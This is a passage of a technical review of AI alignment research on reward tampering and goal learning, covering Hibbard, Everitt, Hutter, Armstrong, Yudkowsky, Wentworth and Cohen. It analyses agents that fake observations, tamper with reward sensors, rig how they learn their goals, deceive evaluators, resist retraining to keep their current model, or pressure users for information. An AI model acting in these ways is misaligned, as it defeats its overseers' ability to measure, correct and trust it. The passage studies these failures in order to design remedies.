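After this period of learning, the agent gets a utility of 1 at each step if one of its actions matches the variable it cannot see. If it overwrites its observations, its guesses become less accurate and its expected utility falls. In the second example, the agent sees the relevant variable directly unless it overwrites its observation. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random, and the agent has to predict the next value. An agent that never overwrites its observations knows the next value on three steps out of four and has an even chance of guessing it on the other, so its average utility is 0.875. An agent that always overwrites them gets 0.5.

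Hibbard concludes that such agents will not deceive themselves, because they need accurate estimates of the environment's variables to get high utility. He acknowledges that he has shown this by example and has not proved it for a broad class of agents. His explanation also depends on the task. The agent has to match a variable, which it must infer in the first example and predict in the second. If one guess is right with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$, the agent can choose the more likely one. Its chance of being right is then the larger of the two probabilities, which is a convex function of $p$, so information helps it guess correctly.

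If the utility were instead 1 whenever the variable was true, and the agent could not change the variable, it would expect the same utility whether it looked or not. It would have no reason to fake an observation or to make a real one, and it would stop looking if that saved even a little effort. Hibbard similarly notes that an agent that has learned an accurate model of a deterministic environment no longer needs observations to predict what will happen. A state-based utility therefore removes the benefit of faking, but the agent keeps its sensors working only while its decisions depend on them.

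### Judging plans by the current model

The agent might still gain by changing whatever produces its beliefs. Suppose the robot's credence that the office is clean is 0.2. It can clean, which would raise this to 0.95, or it can edit its predictive model so that it always outputs 0.99. If it judged each plan by the credence it would have afterwards, it would edit the model, which would then act as a delusion box inside the agent, between its observations and its beliefs.

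Everitt and colleagues prevent this by having the agent judge future situations with the model it has now. If $M_t$ is the model at time $t$ and $B^{M_t}_i$ is the belief state that this model would reach at a later step $i$, the agent values a policy $\pi$ at

$$V_t(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=t+1}^{m}R\big(B^{M_t}_i\big)\;\Big|\;B_t,M_t,\pi\Big].$$

Here $m$ is the last step. Editing the model is worth only 0.2 under this formula, because the current model predicts that the floor will stay dirty.

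Ordinary training can cause a similar problem. One model might represent 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained model represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the old model would then encourage the opposite behaviour, even though the world had not changed.

An agent that foresees such changes may try to preserve its current model so that its later actions still serve its current goal. It might resist retraining that would make it more accurate, unless the designers adjusted the reward function to match each new model. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if its current model would choose all its future actions. This agent has no reason to influence its future model, so its designers could retrain it freely, but they could not rely on it to protect the model from accidents.

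### The conditions for belief-based reward

These results assume that the predictive model is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Suppose a building manager reads the robot's credence on a screen and sends a human cleaner whenever that credence is low. The robot could then get a cleaner office by making itself more pessimistic, which would give it a reason unrelated to evidence to change its beliefs.

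The reward function must also be able to read the agent's beliefs. A simple model might store a single number for the probability that the floor is clean, but a neural network stores its beliefs in thousands of unlabeled numbers. If the reward function misreads some patterns in these numbers as evidence of a clean floor, the agent can earn reward by producing those patterns. Everitt and colleagues point out that when an agent has no reason to tamper with its model, the relation between the world and its beliefs stays stable, so people could in principle learn to interpret those beliefs, but they do not provide a method for doing so.

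Finally, the observations must sometimes reveal whether the event has happened. In the grid, the agent's first views are accurate, and it can clear its lens later by trying to add a fifth fake. The real diamond's position affects what the agent may see later, so training a model to predict observations creates an incentive to track the diamond even behind the fakes. A mess under a rug that nobody ever lifts affects no future image. Training a model only to predict images would create no incentive to represent that mess, and the reward function could not find it in the belief state.

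Everitt and colleagues suggest that the reward function could encourage the agent to produce revealing observations by paying only when it is clear that the agent has completed the task. They do not examine how the shape of the reward affects the choice of tests, but the earlier results on credence can be used to check it. Suppose the designers pay once, at the end, and that the agent's credences are calibrated, so that events to which it gives a credence of 0.8 happen 80 per cent of the time. If the reward equals the final credence in the event $E$, then by conservation of expected evidence

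$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(E\mid\text{history})\mid\pi\big]=P(E\mid\pi).$$

The agent's expected reward is the probability that its policy brings about the event. Scoring the belief is then equivalent to scoring the state, and a test can raise the expected reward only by helping the agent act better.

Rewarding an agent only when success is clear sets a threshold for credence in success, which makes the agent prefer lenient tests again. A strict threshold removes nearly all of the advantage of a lenient test. At a prior of 0.5, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.99 reduces the best lenient test's pass rate from 62.5 to 50.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a perfect test. But an agent whose credence is already above the threshold still has a reason to refuse further tests.

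A convex reward, such as the square of credence, would encourage testing without a threshold, but the agent would accept a lower chance of a clean office to be surer of the result. It would prefer a 60 per cent chance of success followed by a perfect test, with an expected reward of 0.60, to a 70 per cent chance with no test, with an expected reward of 0.49. Designers who want the agent to care only about the event should therefore make the reward linear in credence and require any extra tests separately.

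### Pointing at the right cause

So far, the reward function has been defined using a known part of the belief state that represents a clean floor. When an agent learns its own model, no part is labeled this way. In Hibbard's approach, designers write a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent searches its learned model for something that fits. In his first example, the specification is the variable that the agent cannot see, and exactly one variable fits. If several variables fit a specification, or none do, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that work.

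In the apricot problem, on Arbital, Yudkowsky asks for a method of learning the goal instead. The agent should learn from its early rewards to pursue the apricot, then use a wider range of actions to produce apricots more effectively. At some point in training, the agent must also gain the ability to interfere with any sensor, for instance by putting a television screen in front of it. If one sensor always remained reliable, an agent that had only learned to pursue that sensor's reading would appear to have solved the problem.

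One of the two approaches Yudkowsky describes is causal identification. The agent learns a model of what causes its observations, and the designers identify the variable in that model that represents the apricot. They do this while the agent is still passive and cannot interfere with their signals. The agent then pursues that variable, even if the link between the apricot and the sensors later changes.

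The alternative is to train the agent not to tamper. The designers repeatedly give the agent more possible actions, each time opening an easier way to get reward without producing an apricot. At first, the agent receives an extra signal whenever it has gotten reward this way. Later, the designers turn this signal off, expand the agent's options again, and check whether it still avoids new ways of faking success. The agent must also get better at producing apricots as its options grow, so that it cannot pass just by ceasing to learn.

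Yudkowsky thinks that training against tampering is closer to what researchers could try with existing tools, but he prefers causal identification because it addresses the underlying problem. He argues that if somebody else interferes with the reward button, an agent that has learned only to leave the button alone may have no response, while an agent that pursues apricots has no reason to change its behaviour. He accepts that, in the best case, an agent trained not to tamper might learn to identify apricots as the easiest way to satisfy its training. Causal identification is a reasonable research goal, but he does not supply an algorithm for it, and labels from people make one hard to design.

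### Why labels point to the labeller

*Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (Yudkowsky, 2016) explains the difficulty with an example. One person puts objects on a pedestal in front of a webcam, and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. The strawberry causes her to see it, which leads her to classify it as a strawberry and then press the button. The designers want the agent to learn about the strawberry, but the label it receives is the button press.

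A concept from later in this chain can fit the labels better. If she slips on a banana peel and presses the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, her fall explains the label and no property of strawberries does. The concept "whatever makes her press the button" covers both the strawberries and the scarf. Yudkowsky argues that, for a sufficiently intelligent system, the most accurate classifier of the labels will always include the person and anything else that might press the button.

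However, learning systems often favour simpler hypotheses as well as more accurate ones. Suppose that each extra bit in a hypothesis halves its prior weight, as in AIXI, and that describing the labeller and the button takes 100 more bits than describing a strawberry. If she mislabels 1 per cent of objects, and the longer hypothesis predicts all of her mistakes while the shorter one treats them as random, the longer one becomes more probable after about 1,240 labels. If she mislabels only 0.1 per cent, this takes about 8,800 labels. More careful labelling therefore delays this change, and with no mistakes at all, the strawberry hypothesis would keep its advantage for as long as the agent only watched.

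An agent that experiments would soon lose this protection, because it could press the button with nothing on the pedestal and still get a positive label. Yudkowsky points out that any such test on real objects favours the later cause, for the same reason that Cohen's agent learned to value the camera's image when it held up a piece of paper.

An agent can still learn the wrong goal when the goal is defined over its model of the world instead of its images. Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* considers a system that learns to build bridges from labelled examples. If it learns to classify images, it can fool itself with a video of a bridge, and designers cannot supply a counterexample for every trick. If it classifies states of its world model instead, it can reject a trick it has never encountered, because its model contains no bridge. But the labels fit another concept at least as well,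 namely the situations that people labelled as bridge-building when they trained this system. Designers cannot rule out this concept with a counterexample, because they would have to label the same situation both positive and negative.

Demski suggests asking people about imaginary worlds in which a bridge is built and nobody is there to label it. The two concepts differ in such a world, and people can say which one they meant. Yudkowsky likewise suggests that the agent could describe hypothetical cases to people and ask about them, instead of testing real ones. Both proposals require the agent to describe its model in terms that people understand, which Demski considers a large problem in its own right.

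Yudkowsky also suggests a conservative agent, which would keep as close as possible to the successful examples by buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. This should rule out plastic strawberries, but also any better method that nobody had demonstrated. His other idea is to forbid the agent's concept of a strawberry from depending on the person or the button. But the agent might then learn a very complicated property of the object on the pedestal that in effect predicted what would fool the person. Yudkowsky thinks designers might prevent this by limiting the concept's complexity, or by using an algorithm that keeps everything about the person in a separate part of the model.

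Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* lists what a small demonstration would need. The algorithm must have a causal model of its environment and be able to learn concepts about any level of that model, including its raw input. It must also learn and pursue a goal, and be able to fake its own observations or the objects themselves. It succeeds if it pursues the real object even though it could fake one. Hibbard's agent has a causal model and chooses not to fake its observations even though it can. But it does not learn its goal from labelled examples, which is the step Yudkowsky and Demski find hardest.

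### When the goal has no counterpart in the agent's model

Even a perfect labeller might have in mind something that the agent's model doesn't contain. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) starts from the observation that people care mostly about things they infer rather than see directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. These are latent variables, which a model uses to explain observations but which are not directly observed. People also care about the actual values of these variables, not just their own estimates of them. For example, someone may want a missing friend to be happy even if she will never find out whether the friend is.

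Suppose a person cares about the happiness of ghosts. An assistant that only convinced her that the ghosts were happy would be deceiving her. But if ghosts don't exist, nothing the assistant does could make them happy. Wentworth describes the dilemma this creates for an AI that tries to help her. If it uses her model of the world, it may predict badly, but a better model may not contain the variables her utility depends on.

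Asking a person for more feedback may not help. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She gives a low rank to worlds where news reports show mass graves, but she cannot object to killings that the pictures leave out, so the AI may learn to prefer worlds where the killings stay out of the news. The designers could instead ask her to rank the AI's possible actions. She would then have to predict their effects, and some might not fit her understanding of the world, just as genetic engineering would not have fit a premodern person's. Her own choices reveal even less about what she wants for strangers whose lives she cannot affect, although she may care about them.

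The same difficulty arises when an agent's model changes. An ontology is the set of things and properties that make up the world in a model. *Embedded Agency* lists ontological crises as an open problem. In such a crisis, an agent discovers that its model or goal uses a different ontology from the real world. For example, a robot that learned to value an absence of dirt patches might later replace its model with one that contains only particles. Demski's bridge-building system would keep its original labelled examples and use them to relearn the classifier in the new model. This works if the new model can still distinguish the positive examples from the negative ones, but the concept "what people labelled" would fit the examples as well after the change as it did before.

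Many concepts do seem to survive such changes. Wentworth argues that an alien with a very different model could still recognise trees, because they form a repeating pattern and examining one helps predict others. Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* studies a simple case. The game of life is a grid of cells that change according to simple rules, and a glider is a small pattern that travels across it. The rules cover only individual cells, so a method for finding the gliders behind sensor readings has to identify something the rules don't define. The post treats this as a model for finding a strawberry in a description of the world in terms of fundamental physics.

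*Natural Latents* (2025) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for one agent to be sure that it can translate a latent variable into another agent's model. For example, a variable mediates between two photographs of the same floor if, once its value is known, neither photograph gives any more information about the other. The photographs represent the variable redundantly if either one is enough to work it out. A natural latent meets both conditions. Somebody who expresses a goal in natural latents can therefore expect a later theory to have equivalents of them, provided that the old theory made correct predictions about the relevant parts of the world.

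The agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents, and translation does not stop a robot from tampering with the evidence. If the robot hangs the same picture in front of both cameras, the picture satisfies the conditions, but a mess under a rug does not because neither photograph shows it. Designers would have to choose parts of the world where the mess leaves traces that the robot cannot easily remove.

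Ghosts remain a problem because a correct model contains nothing to translate them into. A reply below Wentworth's post argues that no general method of matching models should settle such cases. People have often discovered that something they valued does not exist, and they have views about how to respond, so the AI should learn which responses they would endorse. The reply also warns against simply replacing a person's beliefs with the AI's. An AI that believed the moon was made of blue cheese could have a person's exact utility function and still make plans that she had good reason to reject, if she did not trust that belief. On this view, the agent has to learn from people both what to want and what to believe on their behalf, and it may be able to influence what they teach it.

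## Learning the goal from evidence without steering the evidence

In value learning, an agent assigns probabilities to several candidate utility functions and updates those probabilities using people's instructions, choices and rewards. Even if all the candidates are state-based, so that a faked picture of a clean floor is worth nothing to the agent, it can still gain by arranging evidence that favors a utility function that is easy to satisfy. For example, a robot that is unsure whether people want the office tidied or left alone can make its job easier by getting somebody to say "leave it alone".

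### Losing a chess game on purpose

Everitt and Hutter work through the problem with an agent that plays chess but isn't sure how the evaluator scores the game. She sees the position and gives a true reward of 1, 0 or −1, which reaches the agent through a sensor that it can alter. They call this design value reinforcement learning, because the agent uses the reward as evidence about the true utility function and tries to maximise that function. In the example, the agent can either reach a neutral position or lose, and it considers two utility functions:

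| Utility function | Probability | Value of a neutral position | Value of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ (the true one) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| $u_2$ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

By these probabilities, a loss is worth $\tfrac23\times(-1)+\tfrac13\times 1=-\tfrac13$, so the agent ought to prefer the neutral position. However, it values an action by predicting the state and the reward, updating on both, and scoring the state with the updated probabilities:

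$$V(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_r B(r\mid s)\sum_u u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r).$$

The distribution $B$ gives the agent's predictions about states and observed rewards, and $C$ gives its probabilities for the utility functions. When the agent updates $C$, it assumes that the observed reward is the true reward, so it rules out every utility function that gives the state a value different from that reward.

If the agent loses and sets its sensor to report 1, it will observe a reward of 1 for a lost game. Only $u_2$ gives a loss that value, so its posterior for $u_2$ is

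$$C(u_2\mid\text{loss},1)=\frac{\tfrac13\times 1}{\tfrac23\times 0+\tfrac13\times 1}=1.$$

A loss is worth 1 under $u_2$, so this action scores 1, while honest play to the neutral position scores 0. The agent therefore loses on purpose, which is worth −1 under the true utility function.

In general, every utility function that still has nonzero probability after the update assigns the state a value equal to the observed reward, so $\sum_u C(u\mid s,r)\,u(s)=r$. The agent's value for an action is then the reward it expects to observe. Everitt and Hutter conclude that without further restrictions, this agent behaves exactly like one that maximises reward.

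The agent goes wrong because it predicts the reward with $B$, which accounts for the altered sensor, but interprets it with $C$, which does not. If the agent used a single consistent model for both, it would learn nothing from a reward it had forced, so it would still give $u_2$ a probability of 1/3 and value the loss at −1/3. Everitt and Hutter consider this design, but it requires specifying how each state of the world alters the reward on its way to the agent, which they fear is too hard.

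### Allowing only actions with consistent evidence

Their remedy is to let the agent act only where $B$ and $C$ agree. Write $C(r\mid s)$ for the total probability of the utility functions that give state $s$ the value $r$. This is how likely each true reward is in that state, given what the agent knows so far. If the sensor is honest, $B$ should give the observed rewards the same probabilities. The agent may therefore take an action only if

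$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ that the action might lead to. In a lost game, $C$ gives −1 a probability of 2/3 and 1 a probability of 1/3. With an honest sensor $B$ does the same, so the rule permits an honest loss. With the sensor stuck at 1, $B$ gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1, so the rule forbids that action.

For any permitted action, the agent's average posterior for a utility function equals its prior:

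$$\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=\sum_r C(r\mid s)\,\frac{C(u)\,C(r\mid s,u)}{C(r\mid s)}=C(u)\sum_r C(r\mid s,u)=C(u).$$

The first step replaces $B$ with $C$, as the rule allows, and applies Bayes' theorem. The last step uses the fact that the probabilities of all the rewards add up to 1. Substituting the result into the value of an action gives

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

The value no longer includes the observed reward, so it depends only on the state and the agent's current probabilities. In the chess example, the neutral position is worth 0 and a loss is worth −1/3, so the agent avoids losing. It can still learn from rewards, because an honest loss followed by a reward of −1 would show that $u_1$ was true.

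Everitt and Hutter add that the rule permits a sensor that always reports 0, and one that swaps 1 and −1. This is a slip, though it doesn't affect the theorem. By their definition, the rule permits these sensors only in the neutral position, where both correctly report the true reward of 0. After a loss, the first would make a reward of 0 certain, although $C$ gives it probability 0, and the second would give a reward of 1 a probability of 2/3 instead of 1/3.

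They also tested the rule in a simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings. The sensor could report the reward accurately, reverse its sign, always report −3 or always report 3. There were seven possible rewards and 10 candidate utility functions, and the agent could go to any state. A reward-maximising agent always chose a state where the sensor reported 3. The agent that followed the rule chose only among permitted states, and under most parameter settings all of these had accurate sensors.

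In the simulation, the program calculated $C$ from $B$ using two states known to have honest sensors. Each such state supplies one equation for each possible reward, so 10 unknown probabilities require at least two states. Needing only a few states is a practical advantage, since designers can probably find them more easily than they can list every form of tampering. But the simulation mainly checks the algebra, because Everitt and Hutter built $B$ from a prior over the same 10 utility functions, which guaranteed that a consistent $C$ existed.

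The theorem covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. A simple extension would have the agent maximise its current average of the utility functions at every step, but the agent would then try to avoid learning, so that its later actions would serve the same average.

The theorem also assumes that $B$ and $C$ agree exactly whenever the sensor is honest. If the evaluator gave the wrong sign for 5 per cent of losses, $B$ would give −1 a probability of 0.65 after an honest loss, while $C$ would give it 0.67. The rule would then forbid an honest action. Everitt and Hutter leave open how well an approximate version would work.

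The rule removes the agent's motive for tampering, but it does not prevent accidents or tampering by others. Accidents are arguably unlikely, because altering a sensor usually takes deliberate effort.

### Conservation of expected ethics

The rule is a version of a principle that *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) calls conservation of expected ethics. Armstrong imagines an agent that thinks it equally likely that baking cakes is right and that killing people is right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 if the view that favors it is correct. It can also ask its programmer first which view is correct, and it will accept the answer.

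If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it values at $0.5\times 3=1.5$. If it asks, it expects to bake one cake half the time and cause three deaths half the time. It scores each outcome by the values it will have after hearing the answer, so asking is worth $0.5\times 1+0.5\times 3=2$, and it asks. An agent that scored its later actions by its present values would count the cake as 0.5 and the deaths as 1.5. Asking would then average 1, which is less than 1.5, so it would refuse to ask.

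Scoring by later values does not solve the whole problem. Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". Asking is then worth 1, because the agent will bake one cake and value it fully. Not asking is still worth 1.5, because the agent remains evenly divided between cake and death until it hears the answer, so it avoids asking. If cakes were easier to produce than deaths, it would be eager to ask, and would give up some utility to get somebody to say "cake".

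Conservation of expected ethics rules this out by requiring, for every utility function $u$ and action $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(u\mid a)\big]=P(u),$$

where $P(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is correct. An agent that expects to hear "cake" must already have changed its probabilities to match. This is conservation of expected evidence applied to goals. An agent that updates correctly on facts satisfies the original rule automatically, but designers have to impose the version for goals. If they tell the agent to adopt whatever goal the programmer names, her answer creates the goal, and until she gives it there may be no fact for the agent to predict.

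Armstrong found that this condition is still too weak. In his next case, the agent can produce either three of the easier option or one of the harder, and it will learn whether cakes or deaths are easier before it acts. If it doesn't ask which is right, it will produce three of the easier option, for an expected value of 1.5. If it asks, a reliable source will say that the harder option is right, and it will produce one of those, for a value of 1. So it doesn't ask. The condition still holds, because cakes and deaths are equally likely to be the harder option, and asking therefore leaves the average probability of each view at 0.5.

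He therefore requires the equation to hold given any fact $h$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(u\mid h,a)\big]=P(u\mid h).$$

An agent that knows what the source would say must now conclude that deaths are right when it learns that cakes are easy. It gains nothing by not asking, because it will choose the hard option anyway. Everitt and Hutter's rule is similarly strict, since $B$ and $C$ must agree in every state the agent might reach, not just on average.

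An agent that met this condition would seek information about its goal only to make better decisions, and would never avoid such information if getting it took no effort or resources. Armstrong doubts anybody knows how to build one, and he suspects requiring the equation to hold for every fact may be too strong. Designers might add a bonus for learning about the goal, but the agent would then have a reason to avoid anyone likely to make it less certain.

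He proposes a cruder alternative, in which the agent is indifferent to changes in its goal. When it switches from utility function $u$ to $v$, its new utility becomes

$$v-\mathbb{E}[v\mid u\to v]+\mathbb{E}[u\mid u\to u].$$

The second term subtracts what the agent expects to achieve under $v$, and the third adds what it would have expected under $u$ if the switch had failed. The agent therefore expects neither to gain nor to lose from the change. It pursues $u$ before the switch and $v$ afterwards, and has no reason to influence which new goal people give it. But before the switch, it would sacrifice any amount of $v$ for a tiny gain in $u$, and it might not protect the mechanism that lets people update its goal.

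### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, distinguish two degrees of protection. They define a learning process as a rule that gives a probability $P(R\mid h)$ to each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations. The process is unriggable if the agent's policy $\pi$ cannot change the average reward function it will learn, so that

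$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$$

is the same for every $\pi$. The same must be true from any later point in the history. Otherwise the process is riggable.

A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on the environment $\mu$, and the agent learns about it by learning which environment it is in:

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable. The paper illustrates the difference with a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what the first parent it asks says. A career in banking is worth 10 if banking is the right goal, and a career in medicine is worth only 1 if medicine is. The process has different properties depending on what the child believes about its parents:

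- If the child knows that the parents agree but not which career they favour, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable. The chance of "banker" is a half whichever parent the child asks, but when they disagree, its choice of parent decides its goal.
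- If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", the process is riggable. It can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without changing which side it will play. It still has an even chance of getting each reward function, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent is rewarded when its opponent wins, and losing a chess game deliberately is much easier than winning one. Armstrong's stricter condition would forbid the swap because, if the coin lands heads, the swap reverses the agent's goal.

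Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has the same average reward functions as some uninfluenceable one. But the goals in the uninfluenceable process can be unreasonable. For the child with independent parents, they construct an equivalent process in which, if both parents would say "banker", the goal is 1.5 times the banking reward minus half the medical one, which no parent would advise.

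An agent with a riggable learning process may accept a loss that is certain under every goal it might learn. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1, whichever career is right. The child who knows what each parent will say still asks her, because $10-1=9$ is more than the 1 it would get after asking its father. But asking him would have given a higher reward under either reward function. The paper proves that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss, and that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would lead the agent to accept one.

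### Using the answer people would have given

Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by having the agent aim at what it would have learned by following some fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a reward function written in an envelope. If the agent must maximise the reward function that somebody will write there in an hour, it can write one itself. But doing so would give it no information about its goal if it had to maximise the function that somebody would have written had nobody turned the agent on.

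The experiment testing this idea used a grid of 12 squares. The agent starts one square from the father and two from the mother, with money on one side and a stethoscope on the other. The money is worth 10 if banking is the right goal, the stethoscope is worth 1 if medicine is, and each step costs 0.1. An agent that hasn't asked either parent gives the two goals equal weight. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so its goal is whatever she would say. Both agents learned by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method for estimating the value of each action.

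| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own learned goal | Its score by the mother's answer | The counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", as the agent knows | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", as the agent knows | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each parent, independently | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
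| The same answer from both, but the agent doesn't know which | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear what it already knows, because only hearing it changes its goal. In the second row, it avoids both parents for the same reason. It knows that either would say "doctor", but until one of them does, the money counts for half of 10. The agent is avoiding a disconfirming observation, but one that would count against a convenient goal instead of against success.

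The scores are less informative, because the comparison treats the mother's answer as correct and only the counterfactual agent has that as its goal. If the default policy had been to walk to the father, his answer would have been the correct one. So in practice, the designers determine whose opinion counts, and under what conditions, when they choose the default policy.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must decide many details in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent".

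### Treating the user's goal as a hidden fact

Everitt and colleagues compare counterfactual reward functions with what they call direct learning. A direct learner treats its user's intended reward function as fixed but unknown, and the user's words and actions as evidence about it. The agent cannot change this function, so its only reason to influence the evidence is to make the evidence more informative. This result assumes that the evidence affects the world only through the agent's actions, that the intended reward function provides no information about how the world works, and that the reward does not depend directly on the evidence.

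Another version of the grid of rocks and diamonds illustrates both designs. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function at first wrongly rewards rocks. The user corrects it when the agent visits her, and the agent can also change it by stepping on two special cells. An ordinary agent changes the reward function to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both. A direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy visits her as soon as possible, then collects diamonds. A counterfactual agent whose default policy is to go to the user and stay there first learns how she makes updates. It can then predict her correction, and it also collects diamonds.

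Neither design gives the agent a reason to steer the user towards an easy goal, but both give it a reason to get more information. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent might forcefully interrogate its user to find out what she prefers. A direct learner would count her distress against interrogating her only if its candidate reward functions gave weight to distress, and even then the value of knowing her goal might be greater.

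Direct learning also depends heavily on the likelihood, which is the agent's model of how the user's words and actions relate to what she wants. The agent never observes the intended reward function, so it cannot learn this model from data, and the designers must supply it. Designers often assume that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. But this assumption does not describe messages the agent has tampered with, and a wrong model could lead the agent to dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

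A counterfactual agent does not need the designers to supply a likelihood. It can learn how the user's feedback works, as long as the same process would operate under the default policy. But it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under that policy. Suppose a cleaning robot's default policy is to stand still. It throws away some papers, and the user tells it to stop. If it had stood still, she would have had no reason to mention the papers, so it may keep throwing papers away.

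Everitt and colleagues suggest a safeguard against this kind of failure. The agent would plan as if its current learning process would never change, and so would have no reason to stop people from changing it. If the process began to cause problems, the user could replace it with one that always returned the current reward function. She could then correct that function directly, without persuading the agent that her correction was good evidence.

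### A goal that no reward can refute

Cohen's blog post *Not Deceiving the Evaluator* proposes an agent that models the evaluator's mistakes. The agent and the evaluator see the same actions, observations and rewards, but may have different beliefs about the state of the world. The agent assumes the evaluator forms a belief about what has happened, draws one possibility at random from that belief, and gives a reward equal to the utility of that possibility. The agent tries to maximise the utility of what has really happened. Cohen conjectured that the agent would not try to deceive the evaluator, because she gives more useful evidence about her utility function when she knows more about the state.

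An example from the discussion below the post supports the conjecture in a simple case. The agent is almost certain of the evaluator's utility function. A good state worth 10 per step looks exactly like a bad one worth −1. The agent could exploit the evaluator's mistaken belief about where they started to reach the bad state while she gave the good one a probability of 4/5. Her rewards would then average 7.8 per step. The agent honestly tries to reach the good state instead, because it expects the deception to be worth only −1 per step.

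An objection from the same discussion applies when the agent is less sure of the evaluator's utility function. One candidate function assigns each history the reward that this evaluator would give on seeing its observations. If this were her utility function, she would always know its value exactly, since she sees all the observations. Her actual rewards also match it, whatever she really cares about, so no reward can refute this candidate. Under it, deceiving her is as good as succeeding. Everitt and Hutter found the same problem in value reinforcement learning, where a candidate utility function that scores the sensor's output always fits the observed reward, whether or not the agent has tampered with the sensor.

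The objection removes the general assurance that Cohen hoped for but does not show that the agent will always deceive. Whether it deceives depends on the probability of the bad candidate, $w$. Suppose a robot can cover any mess, the office is already clean with probability 0.2, and the only other candidate values a clean office at 1 and a dirty one at 0. Covering the mess is worth $0.2(1-w)+w$. If cleaning would raise the chance of a clean office to 0.95, covering is better only when $w$ is above 0.94. If cleaning would raise it only to 0.5, covering is better when $w$ is above 0.375. The probability of the bad candidate could also grow, because any mistake by the evaluator that the agent's model of her failed to predict would support that candidate.

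Everitt and Hutter suggest restricting the candidate utility functions to those that don't depend on the state of the sensors. They prove that an agent that follows the consistency rule then has no reason to tamper with the reward, either to change its goal or to satisfy it directly. But the designers would have to identify which parts of the agent's model represent the sensors. For Cohen's agent, they would also have to exclude functions that depend on what the evaluator would think, while keeping those that depend on what she really wants.

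## Signals that are harder to spoof, and ways to detect spoofing

An agent that learns its goal from rewards has to know which rewards to trust. The consistency rule for value reinforcement learning relied on a few states where the designers knew the sensor was accurate. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) asked how well any agent can do when some of its rewards may be false, and what other feedback would help.

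### Rewards that may be false

Their model gives each state $s$ a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1. A corruption function $C_s$ turns this into the reward that the agent observes:

$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

Where the sensor is accurate, $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it full reward, so $C_s$ returns 1 there whatever the true reward is. The model covers accidents as well as tampering. The measure of an agent's performance is its regret, which is the true reward it misses compared with an agent that knew its environment completely.

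If every corruption function is possible, no agent does well in every environment. Each environment has a counterpart in which a true reward of $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption function cancels the change, so the agent observes the same rewards and acts the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two environments add up to 1 per step, so it can do well in one only by doing badly in the other. Everitt and colleagues conclude that any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The robot might decide to distrust the reward it observes in the shower and bake cakes instead, but it can't rule out that the reward for cakes is the false one.

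Designers usually know more than this. For example, they may know that only a few states are corrupt, that most states have a decent true reward, and that the agent can go to any state and stay there. Even then, an agent that treats observed rewards purely as evidence about the true ones can lose almost all the reward it could have earned. After visiting every state, it settles in the one that seems best, but that state has the lowest true reward in at least one environment that fits all its observations. With 100 risky states, two of which may be corrupt, the loss can reach 0.99 per step.

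This is a worst-case result, and an agent with a sound prior would often do much better. But an agent that searches for high rewards is especially likely to find states where a fault has inflated them, so the worst case matters more than it would if faults were scattered at random.

### Feedback from other places

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. For example, the robot can observe the shower's reward only when it is in the shower, where its sensor is broken. Everitt and colleagues call feedback decoupled if the agent can also learn about a state's reward while it is in other states.

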